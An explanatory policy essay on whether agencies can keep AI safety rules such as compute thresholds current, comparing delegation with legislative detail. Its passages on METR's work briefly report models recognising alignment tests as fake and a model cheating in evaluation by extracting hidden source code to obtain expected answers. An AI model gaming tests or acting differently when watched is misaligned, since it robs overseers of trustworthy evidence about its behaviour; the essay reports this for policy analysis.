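# Can secondary rulemaking keep AI safety requirements current?

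## What secondary rules are and how AI safety requirements go out of date

In secondary rulemaking, a government or an agency writes binding rules under a power that a legislature has given it. The statute that grants the power is primary law, which here means any statute passed by a legislature, though EU lawyers often reserve the phrase for the treaties. Much of the regulation of food, medicines, aircraft and banks works this way. Legislators in the European Union and several American states have now placed safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Those models change within months, and legislatures rarely move that fast, so the question is whether secondary rules could keep the duties current.

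Britain regulates car tyres through both kinds of law. The Road Traffic Act 1988 lets a minister make regulations on vehicle construction and maintenance. The minimum tread depth, now 1.6 millimetres for a car, appears only in the regulations. It was 1 millimetre until 1992, when the regulations were amended without a new Act of Parliament.

Secondary rules differ mainly in who can block them. In the EU, the Commission (the Union's executive) can adopt a delegated act to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts, but either the Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can block it. Committees of national officials supervise implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. An American agency usually works by notice and comment: it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule,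 which a court can strike down.

Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law and is not binding. A firm may depart from guidance if it can show that it complies with the law by other means. Harmonised standards fall between guidance and binding rules. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. EU financial regulation combines framework laws, secondary rules and guidance in a layered arrangement called the Lamfalussy system.

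### The details that age

An AI safety law has to specify whom it covers, what they must test, which safeguards they must have and what they must report. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must supply technical documentation, instructions and a summary of the training, and must follow copyright law. Providers of larger models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

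Any of these can go out of date, and the testing duties may do so in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, publishes research updates in a series called *Notes*. In a November 2026 study in that series, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the test environment looks fake. If a statute named a particular alignment test, developers would have to keep running it after their models had learned to recognise it, and good results would become weaker and weaker evidence of alignment.

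### The compute threshold

The question of coverage usually comes down to a number. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model, or its developer, falls under the law. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation for language models is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

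Training computation appeals to legislators as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. It has also been a fair guide to ability, since larger training runs have consistently produced better models.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model by decision if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses 10^26 and counts computation from the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Bills in the US Congress have also used 10^26.

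### Too much and too little

A fixed threshold can come to cover too much as training computation grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifty times the EU's threshold and five times California's. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, a gap that fivefold annual growth covers in about 17 months.

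The number of developers who can afford a run of a given size also rises. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, which cuts the chip cost of a 10^25 run by about a third each year. Eventually, duties that legislators designed for the leading developers will also apply to average models from average firms.

Whether this drift is a fault depends on what the threshold was for. If legislators picked 10^25 to single out a handful of leading developers, the drift is an error. But if they picked it because a model of that size could do serious harm, they should have wanted the list of covered models to grow, since the same model can do much the same harm three years later unless defences have improved.

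Requirements can also fail by covering too little, and better training methods are one cause. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) measured this effect by training small models on combinations of publicly known model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, then comparing their scores on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, reaching a given score took about 1/44 as much computation by the end of the period, so efficiency nearly doubled every year. The runs used only public methods and at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so the rate at the frontier could well be different.

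Efficiency gains appear to have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied figures that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. The figures track log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so these numbers do not isolate efficiency, but steady growth in computation would not by itself produce such a sharp change.

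Requirements also go out of date because developers improve models after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A law can count the operations used in that stage, as California's does, but the count does not measure how much capability each operation adds.

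A training threshold also does not cover the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models, such as o3, produce long stretches of working before they answer, and they often do better when they have room for more. On Epoch AI's capability index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models.

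The two failures, covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones, call for opposite corrections. If an agency finds a dozen harmless models above 10^25 FLOP and one dangerous, efficiently trained model at 5 × 10^24, raising the threshold to 10^26 may exempt the dozen but leaves the dangerous model even further below it. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 covers the dangerous model, but also many others that raise no concern. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives as examples "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computation is a reason to raise it because it brings ordinary models over the line. The article does not specify which reason should take priority.

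Requirements could instead be based on something other than computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation alone, because so much of the recent progress seems to come from efficiency. One gap is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica, Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, also expects a cap on pretraining to push developers to get more out of reinforcement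 learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

This exchange concerns voluntary limits, but a rulemaker would face the same difficulty. The measure itself may need to change, and an updating power (a clause that lets an executive or agency change a requirement without a new statute) is of little use here if it covers only the numerical limit. Article 51 goes somewhat further because it also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators it uses to judge a model.

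Some gaps are too large for an ordinary updating power to fill. Ojanen notes that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, did not consider general-purpose models. It regulated particular uses of AI, such as those in education or law enforcement. After ChatGPT and its rivals spread from late 2022, legislators added a new set of duties for general-purpose models, despite initial opposition from France, Germany and Italy. They could do so because the Act had not yet been passed. Had it already been in force, a power to adjust its technical details could hardly have covered a new class of product.

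### How far a rule falls behind

Rulemakers can learn more from what AI systems can do than from the computation and efficiency that go into building them. The best-known measure of these capabilities over time is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work.

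METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that AI models' time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days from 2023 onwards (confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024 onwards. These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the earlier, smaller task set, the estimate from 2023 onwards was 165 days.

Since then, models have begun to exceed what the test can measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if the evaluators scored cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if they scored it as success. They regarded neither number as a robust measurement. In November, Kinniment,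 Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of their paper that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...". If a 2025 statute had used a fixed time horizon as its trigger, whether it covered a model could now depend on how evaluators scored cheating.

Rule lag is the time between the change that makes a requirement out of date and the day a corrected one applies. If the measured trends hold, frontier training computation grows 25-fold during a two-year lag, and the time horizon, which doubles every 131 days, grows nearly fiftyfold. During a three-month lag, both grow by about half or a little more. These figures don't measure growth in danger, and some requirements, such as a duty to report serious incidents, may stay suitable throughout. But cutting the lag from two years to three months would solve most of the problem for thresholds and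 named tests.

Drafting, consultation, periods for objection and lawsuits all slow secondary rules, and an agency may leave its power unused. People who want an agency to write the detail are more hopeful that the rules can be made in close to three months than people who would keep the detail with the legislature or leave it to standards bodies, auditors and the developers themselves. They disagree about expertise too, because developers hold much of the evidence that a rulemaker would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on unusually deep access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

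A rulemaker that depends on developers risks capture, in which the firms it regulates steer it towards their interest and away from the public's. Ojanen sees that risk in the AI Act's reliance on private standards bodies, where industry is strong and the public can see little of the work. On accountability, Ojanen finds a tension between democratic government and rules built to last, since such rules often give discretion to technical bodies and allow constant amendment without parliamentary debate. Setting a threshold is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, so someone whom voters can remove may need the power to stop or reverse it.

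## The case for letting an agency write the technical detail

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant described it in 2011 in fields such as robotics and biotechnology. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg applied it to the EU's AI Act, which was then near the end of negotiations. A government can close the gap by slowing the technology or by speeding up its oversight. Emborg thought both worth exploring but wrote mainly about oversight, which legislators control more directly. One way to speed up oversight is to let an executive or agency write the rules that change most often.

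At full strength, the argument has six steps:

1. Developers change AI models within months, and a legislature cannot revise a statute that often. Even a small amendment needs a new bill, time for debate and a majority.
2. Principles age more slowly than parameters. A duty to keep catastrophic risk low can outlast several generations of models, while a named test or a FLOP count may not outlast one.
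3. Principles alone leave developers unsure what counts as compliance and make enforcement expensive, so somebody has to write the detail.
4. An agency can write it better than a legislature because it can hire specialists, work on the subject full time and require information from developers.
5. An agency can also revise it faster. It can change one number without reopening the whole bargain behind the statute, in which every party might ask for something in return for its vote.
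6. The legislature stays in charge. It sets the aims and limits of the power, and it can keep a veto over the rules or take the power back.

The legislature should therefore enact the principles and leave the agency to write and revise the detail.

### What its supporters propose

Emborg wanted the Commission to have broad power to amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry heavy duties. The draft list had areas, such as law enforcement, and particular uses within each area, such as predicting whether a person will reoffend. The Commission's proposal would have let it amend only the uses. Emborg favoured the Parliament's May 2023 proposal, which would also have let the Commission add, remove and amend whole areas. Emborg also wanted a strong AI Office in close contact with developers.

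Emborg conceded that this would somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy, but replied that the Parliament or the Council could block a delegated act or revoke the power, and that up-to-date rules gain legitimacy by working better. Emborg's reply to the objection that changeable rules would scare off investors is weaker. It pointed to the billions that European governments were putting into AI, but companies that receive subsidies still don't know which rules they will face next year.

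Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that obligations can change without undermining legal certainty if firms can find out what their obligations are and know when and how they will change. Schrepel would divide each law into essential elements, which only the legislature could change, and technical elements, which could be changed faster. Regulators might review technical annexes every year, operational provisions every three years and the core framework every five. At each review, they would have to propose a change or explain why not. Measured events, such as a rise in harmful incidents, would trigger a review automatically, and emergencies would have a faster procedure.

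Schrepel also replies to the complaint that small firms cannot afford to keep up with changing rules. Obsolete rules impose costs too, and an agency that can tighten a rule can also relax it, whereas a legislature rarely repeals one.

This timetable would suit many digital markets better than it suits frontier AI. On the trends described earlier, training computation grows fivefold between annual reviews, and METR's time horizon grows nearly sevenfold. Much of the updating would therefore depend on the automatic triggers, and Schrepel found few of them in existing law. Of eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024, only the AI Act and the Chips Act had a developed set of indicators for judging how well the law was working.

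*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, recommends periodic review and step-by-step updating as the default for all emerging technologies. Regulators know little about a new technology at first, the technology keeps changing, and firms may respond to a rule by finding ways around it. A rule that was right at first may therefore need correcting even if the technology does not change. These are good reasons to revise rules often, but they do not show whether an agency or a legislature should do it.

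Researchers who focus on frontier AI have become more cautious about detailed rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed that AI researchers, safety experts, academics and consumer representatives should develop safety standards and keep refining them. Over time the standards could become legal requirements, and a supervisory authority could fine developers who broke them. If models became dangerous enough, developers might also need a licence. The paper also warned that governments that acted too early could freeze immature practices into law, and that a regulator short of expertise would be open to capture by industry. It suggested, among other remedies, consulting independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking and making regulators wait before taking jobs in the industry.

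A year later, two of those researchers, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, and their colleagues advised against writing most of the detail yet. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) considered a duty to adopt a "responsible capability scaling" policy, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models gain dangerous abilities. It concluded that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise to specify such a policy. Most of the expertise was inside the AI companies, and the details might need to change faster than these bodies usually manage.

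They recommended that legislators require developers to follow broad principles, that regulators closely supervise how developers do so, and that governments urgently build their own expertise. More specific rules could come later. They thought a regulator might be able to judge whether one company's safeguards were adequate well before it could write good rules for the whole industry. They accepted most of the case for delegation but postponed step 4, in which the agency knows enough to write the detail.

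### When a legislature gains by delegating

Political scientists have a standard model of this choice. A legislature knows what outcome it wants but is unsure which rule will produce it. An agency knows more about the consequences but may want a different outcome. If the harm from a bad rule grows with the square of its distance from the right one, the legislature gains from delegating when

b² + e² + m < s²

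where s is the legislature's typical error if it writes the rule itself, e is the agency's typical error, b is the gap between what the agency wants and what the legislature wants, and m is the cost of monitoring the agency.

Suppose a legislature would set a compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the figure that would best serve its aims is equally likely to be 10^24 or 10^26. Its error is then one power of ten. If harm is the square of the error, measured in powers of ten, the expected harm is 1. An agency with better information has a typical error of half a power of ten, or a factor of about three, but it is also somewhat friendlier to industry and aims half a power of ten too high. The expected harm is then 0.25 from the agency's error plus 0.25 from its bias, or 0.5, so the legislature should delegate unless monitoring the agency costs more than the 0.5 reduction in harm is worth. If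 the agency aimed a full power of ten too high, the expected harm would be 1.25, and the legislature would do better to set the number itself despite knowing less.

Delegation therefore works best when the agency shares the legislature's aims, has real expertise and is easy to monitor. Schuett and colleagues draw similar criteria from the literature on regulation. They would leave specifying a requirement to whoever has the relevant knowledge, can easily update the requirement and has incentives that match its purpose. They add that a higher body should be able to supervise the work or take it back.

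Legislators may find it harder to monitor an agency's work in AI than in most fields. They can inspect the work themselves, or save effort by waiting for complaints. If they rely on complaints, they will hear mostly from developers, who notice at once when a rule is too strict, because the public may not notice that a rule is too lax until something goes wrong. A veto doesn't solve this, since legislators who delegated because they did not understand the subject may struggle to recognise a bad rule.

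The model also assumes that legislators delegate to get better policy. Sometimes they delegate to avoid blame for a hard choice, and then their delegating isn't evidence that the agency knows more.

### Speed and knowledge

Fast technical change raises s, because a number in a statute drifts further from the right one between amendments. Supporters often leave out that change also raises e unless the agency revises its rules more often than the legislature would. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, agrees that Congress has failed to keep up with technology but adds that "agencies are overwhelmed too".

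The case for delegation holds only if an agency is faster than a legislature over the whole rule lag, including the time it takes to notice that a rule is out of date. If an agency's lag is two years and a legislature's is three, delegation brings a modest gain, but it brings none if the agency does not use its power.

The argument from knowledge depends on two conditions. The agency must know more than the legislature, which is easy to satisfy in a technical field, though legislatures can also hire advisers and hold hearings. It must also know enough to write a rule that does more good than a general principle would. An agency can meet the first condition without meeting the second, and Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that regulators were in roughly that position.

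The US military developed nuclear technology, so American nuclear regulators began with more relevant expertise than the industry had. Even so, their detailed rules for power plants failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and many thought the rules too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. AI regulators, by contrast, start with less expertise than the companies they regulate.

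Reporting duties could narrow the gap. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a rule, proposed by the US Commerce Department under President Biden, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. The paper estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. An agency whose access to information depends on a president's order can lose that access after the next election, so supporters of delegation have reason to want the statute itself to require reporting.

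### Thresholds and duties

A legislature can let an agency decide which developers a law covers, what those developers must do, or both. Many people who would let the agency set the coverage threshold would hesitate to let it write the safety duties.

Winter and Bullock make the clearest case for letting an agency decide which models a law covers. They argue that an agency can update the definition of a "frontier model" more quickly and reliably than a legislature can amend a statute. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure omits earlier experiments, but the gap is so wide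 that the threshold would have looked out of date within months of the bill's passage. California would have needed a new bill to change it.

The same history shows why a legislature might want a fixed number. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition and no cost threshold, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the threshold to assure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. The law could not have given that assurance if an agency had been able to lower the threshold. Winter and Bullock accept that the worry about unaccountable agencies is reasonable, and would address it, at least in part, by limiting the scope of the agency's power and keeping it answerable to Congress and the White House.

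They are far more wary about the safety duties. They want governments to gather information and build expertise now, but to hold back from detailed rules until the risks are better understood. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress tried to regulate home taping in advance, and the personal computer soon made the Act mostly obsolete. An agency could have made the same mistake, because nobody foresaw how people would copy music.

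The delegation model helps explain why the two questions get different answers. A legislature can state a threshold's purpose in a sentence, such as covering the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, and then check a single number against that purpose. Safety duties involve harder judgements about how much risk is acceptable and how much developers should spend to reduce it. When an agency writes these duties, it has more room to pursue its own preferences, its errors are likely to be larger, and its work is harder for legislators to check.

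However, changing a threshold is hard to separate from changing duties. Lowering a threshold imposes every duty in the statute on companies that previously had none, which may matter more to them than a new duty would matter to OpenAI. Coverage also depends on more than the threshold. As Winter and Bullock point out, the AI Act lets regulators decide much about which models pose systemic risk, but legislators chose to regulate models rather than companies. It is now often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with the full set of duties, and regulators cannot settle that by changing the threshold.

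The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and let that official raise the coverage thresholds. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that Congress must ensure the regulatory framework "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". Another sponsor, Scott Peters, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us". Both statements are about pace, and neither explains why an official should write the safety requirements instead of Congress. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced,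 and had taken no further action by early September.

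## The case for keeping the detail with the legislature

Some technical provisions determine who pays for safety and who bears the danger. If an official raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, developers no longer have to pay to test models between the two figures, and the public bears whatever risk the tests would have uncovered. People who want legislators to keep such decisions usually accept that officials know more about AI, but argue that this expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable, and that whoever decides should answer to voters. They add that developers need stable rules to plan around, and that a later government may use an agency's open-ended powers for purposes the legislature never intended.

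### Skeleton bills

British parliamentarians have worked out the democratic argument in detail, though mostly on subjects other than AI. They mainly object to skeleton bills, which leave nearly all of their policy to regulations that ministers write later. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks the powers that each bill would give to ministers, argued in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) that a bill should itself contain the main points of policy and leave only detailed implementation to regulations. The committee had denounced just four bills as skeletal in roughly its first five years, during the 1990s, but found that the number had since grown markedly.

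Parliament scrutinises bills much more closely than regulations. Members of both Houses go through a bill line by line and can amend it at several stages. With rare exceptions, they cannot amend regulations, and they debate them once in each House, if at all. Suppose a minister's regulations raised a compute threshold and also tightened incident reporting. A member who wanted only the tighter reporting would have to accept both changes or lose both. Parliament rarely rejects regulations. In *Government by Diktat* (2021), the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee found that the Lords had defeated the government on only five sets of regulations since 1968.

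That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Lords are unelected and by convention seldom reject regulations, and ministers may drop regulations they expect to lose. A bill doesn't guarantee real scrutiny either, since a government with a large majority can usually pass the bill it wants. But a detailed bill at least makes ministers reveal their policy before the vote.

Neither committee opposed delegation itself. In 1993 the Delegated Powers Committee had recognised a case for some "Henry VIII powers", which let a minister amend an Act by regulation. Its examples included updating lists and raising sums of money in line with inflation. A power to change a compute threshold in a statute would be a Henry VIII power, and the case for it depends largely on whether the change resembles an adjustment for inflation. A minister who raises a fine in line with prices follows an index and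 preserves what Parliament decided. Nobody has such an index for training computation, and technical progress can justify raising or lowering the threshold, so whoever changes it has to decide again whom the law should cover.

In 2024 British ministers defended a skeleton bill with much the same argument that supporters of delegation make about AI. The Product Regulation and Metrology Bill would let ministers rewrite the safety rules for a huge variety of products, and the government told Parliament that it needed to be nimble in this "very technical area of law". In *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill* (2024), the Delegated Powers Committee agreed that the bill had to delegate some powers, but concluded that it shifted power to ministers "to an unacceptable extent". It objected, among other things, that ministers could use the powers without consulting anyone, meeting any criteria or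 satisfying any meaningful precondition. The bill nevertheless became law on 21 July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*.

Most of these objections would not apply to a narrow power to adjust one AI threshold for a stated purpose and after consultation. A power to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is closer to what the committee condemned, unless the statute also specifies what those requirements must achieve.

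### Planning a training run

Developers reserve chips and electricity for a large training run long before it starts. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 while the run was under way, the company could have to carry out evaluations, report incidents and add security measures it had not budgeted for. A legislature could make the same change, but the company would probably have known about it in advance.

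Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, examined how flexibility affects the Act's predictability while it was still in draft. They drew on a tradition in legal sociology that treats predictability as one of law's purposes. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert counted securing people's expectations among law's five main tasks. In their view, each flexible element makes a law less predictable, and the AI Act had several, including voluntary codes, delegated and implementing acts, and harmonised standards. Larsson and colleagues thought flexibility unavoidable in a law about AI, so they do not argue against delegation, but they do identify a loss of predictability that its supporters need to take into account.

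An agency can reduce the disruption to developers' plans by giving notice, as Schrepel's timetable would. An agency that gave a year's warning would disrupt plans less than a legislature that amended a statute in a week. But the year of warning is also a year of rule lag, so an agency that gives developers more certainty updates its rules more slowly.

Delegation can also leave companies waiting for a rule. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the US Congress had an agency define which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the definition was still unsettled four years later, and describes a similar difficulty with the phrase "critical safety incident" in AI legislation. A definition in the Act itself might have been cruder, but companies would have had it in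 2022.

### Distrust of open powers

Advocates of light regulation fear that agencies will expand their own role. The Townhall opinion piece *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* (2024) made this argument about the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models and developed voluntary standards. Companies may come to treat such standards as compulsory, and the institute would then be regulating companies without a vote in Congress.

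Others worry about how future administrations would use the powers given to agencies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* criticizes a 391-page draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that would give federal agencies sweeping authority to issue guidance. The draft includes measures against political bias in AI systems. The institute, a free-market think tank, expects a future progressive administration to "flip the script" and use the same powers to police opinions. The institute also objects to detailed rules from Congress, because it wants a statute that would mostly forbid the federal government to regulate AI.

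The best recent evidence for this distrust is the White House's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how an executive order set up a supposedly voluntary system for evaluating frontier models. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the controls so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. The company said officials had earlier assured it that the model was safe. The government gave its evidence verbally, and there was no public standard for when a model was too dangerous to release. In August, Londoño cited reports that the White House would not publish its testing framework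 either.

Londoño wants Congress to create a "statutorily bound regime" with clear criteria and limits on the regulator. Some specialists who favour frontier safety legislation reached a similar conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that even if the decision was justified, the government had improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and had denied the company due process.

This episode is a better argument for passing a statute than for putting all the technical detail in it. The White House was not using a rulemaking power that Congress had written for AI. Notice-and-comment rulemaking, which requires public reasons and allows court review, would address much of Londoño's complaint. Londoño considers even the Food and Drug Administration's approval process better in this respect, despite thinking it a bad model for AI.

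Safety advocates fear the opposite, that a government hostile to regulation will use its discretion to weaken protection. The Biden-era proposal to make developers report their safety tests did not survive the change of president. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, insists that the consequences of breaking safety standards "cannot be subject to political whims". It also wants a government authority to set those standards. Under that approach, an administration would not control the duty or the penalties, but Congress would not have to write every test.

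A similar worry arose in Britain over the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme that would let the government modify regulations for companies testing AI products. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the scheme could never modify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the scheme would have safeguards (Hansard, 2026). Peers could secure a firmer guarantee by writing the protected duties into an Act. The FRONTIER Act would create a power to raise coverage thresholds. By the same reasoning, that power needs tighter limits than a power to lower them, because every increase releases some developers from the law.

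### Whether a legislature can keep up

Statutes are hard to amend, which protects the duties they contain from a hostile government but also tends to make their mistakes last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for not writing today's technical safety standards into the statute, since they would soon be wrong or irrelevant.

The Delegated Powers Committee argued that legislatures can act quickly when they need to, citing Brexit and the pandemic. In both cases, though, Parliament moved fast partly by delegating. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week, but ministers made most of the lockdown rules by regulation under a public health Act of 1984. The committee itself complained that several Brexit bills were skeletal, leaving the detail to ministers.

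Leaving out the detail does not always save time. The British government introduced a skeletal Childcare Bill soon after the 2015 general election. Elizabeth Gardiner, the head of the office that drafts government bills, told the committee that the bill "ground to a halt for months" while ministers worked out the policy and added it.

In the United States, Obernolte and Trahan reworked an earlier frontier AI bill into the FRONTIER Act in about seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). But the earlier bill had taken months to negotiate, and redrafting a bill quickly does not mean it will pass quickly. After the November elections, Londoño (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation would also have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light-touch regulation. Legislatures tend to move fastest in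 emergencies, and a threshold that has slowly become outdated rarely seems urgent.

Sunset clauses are meant to deal with this inertia by giving a law or power an expiry date, so that legislators must vote again to keep it. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee wanted British ministers to use them more. Some do return decisions to the legislature. *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers*, by Eccles and Chen, describes ministers' powers to amend laws inherited from the EU. Those powers were due to expire in 2026, after which reform of the inherited laws would depend more on Parliament.

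Other sunset clauses give the legislature less control. The Energy Prices Act 2022 gave a minister a temporary power to help with energy costs. In April 2026 the government extended that power by six months through regulations, which went before a delegated legislation committee (Vaz, 2026). The extension did not need a new Act, so members had no bill to amend.

American surveillance law has a longer and more mixed record. Congress put expiry dates on several powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, made most of them permanent in 2006 and extended the rest in 2010 and 2011 with little change. At the 2015 deadline it made a substantial reform, ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but Edward Snowden had exposed that programme two years earlier. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension, and the remaining powers lapsed. These cases are too few to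 show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that a deadline produces a vote more reliably than a careful review, and that outside events may decide whether a careful review happens.

A sunset clause is also riskier for a safety duty than for a surveillance power. If legislators deadlock over renewal, the duty expires, and a president who dislikes it need only veto the renewal. It is safer to put the expiry date on the agency's power to update the rules, provided the existing rules stay in force when that power ends.

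The remaining reply is that legislatures can write statutes that need little updating. Larsson and colleagues mention Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915, which still governs how people make contracts despite a century of new technology. Its general terms have lasted partly because courts interpret them for new circumstances. Courts could do the same for a duty to take reasonable care with dangerous models, but only when a dispute comes before them, and developers would want to know what the duty requires before a catastrophe happens.

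A legislature can also make a statute's coverage more durable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that a frontier AI statute cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. It points to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the company because risky products change quickly. Defining large developers by their spending keeps the coverage from going out of date whenever algorithms improve, though it could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Financial agencies still write many rules for the companies they supervise, so stable coverage has not removed the need for changing duties.

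California's SB 53 comes closest to a working example of this approach. Legislators removed a rulemaking power from the bill before passing it, and relied mainly on duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports this choice because such duties leave room for experiment and can inform later laws. It also warns that the duties could become a formality, since large developers must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

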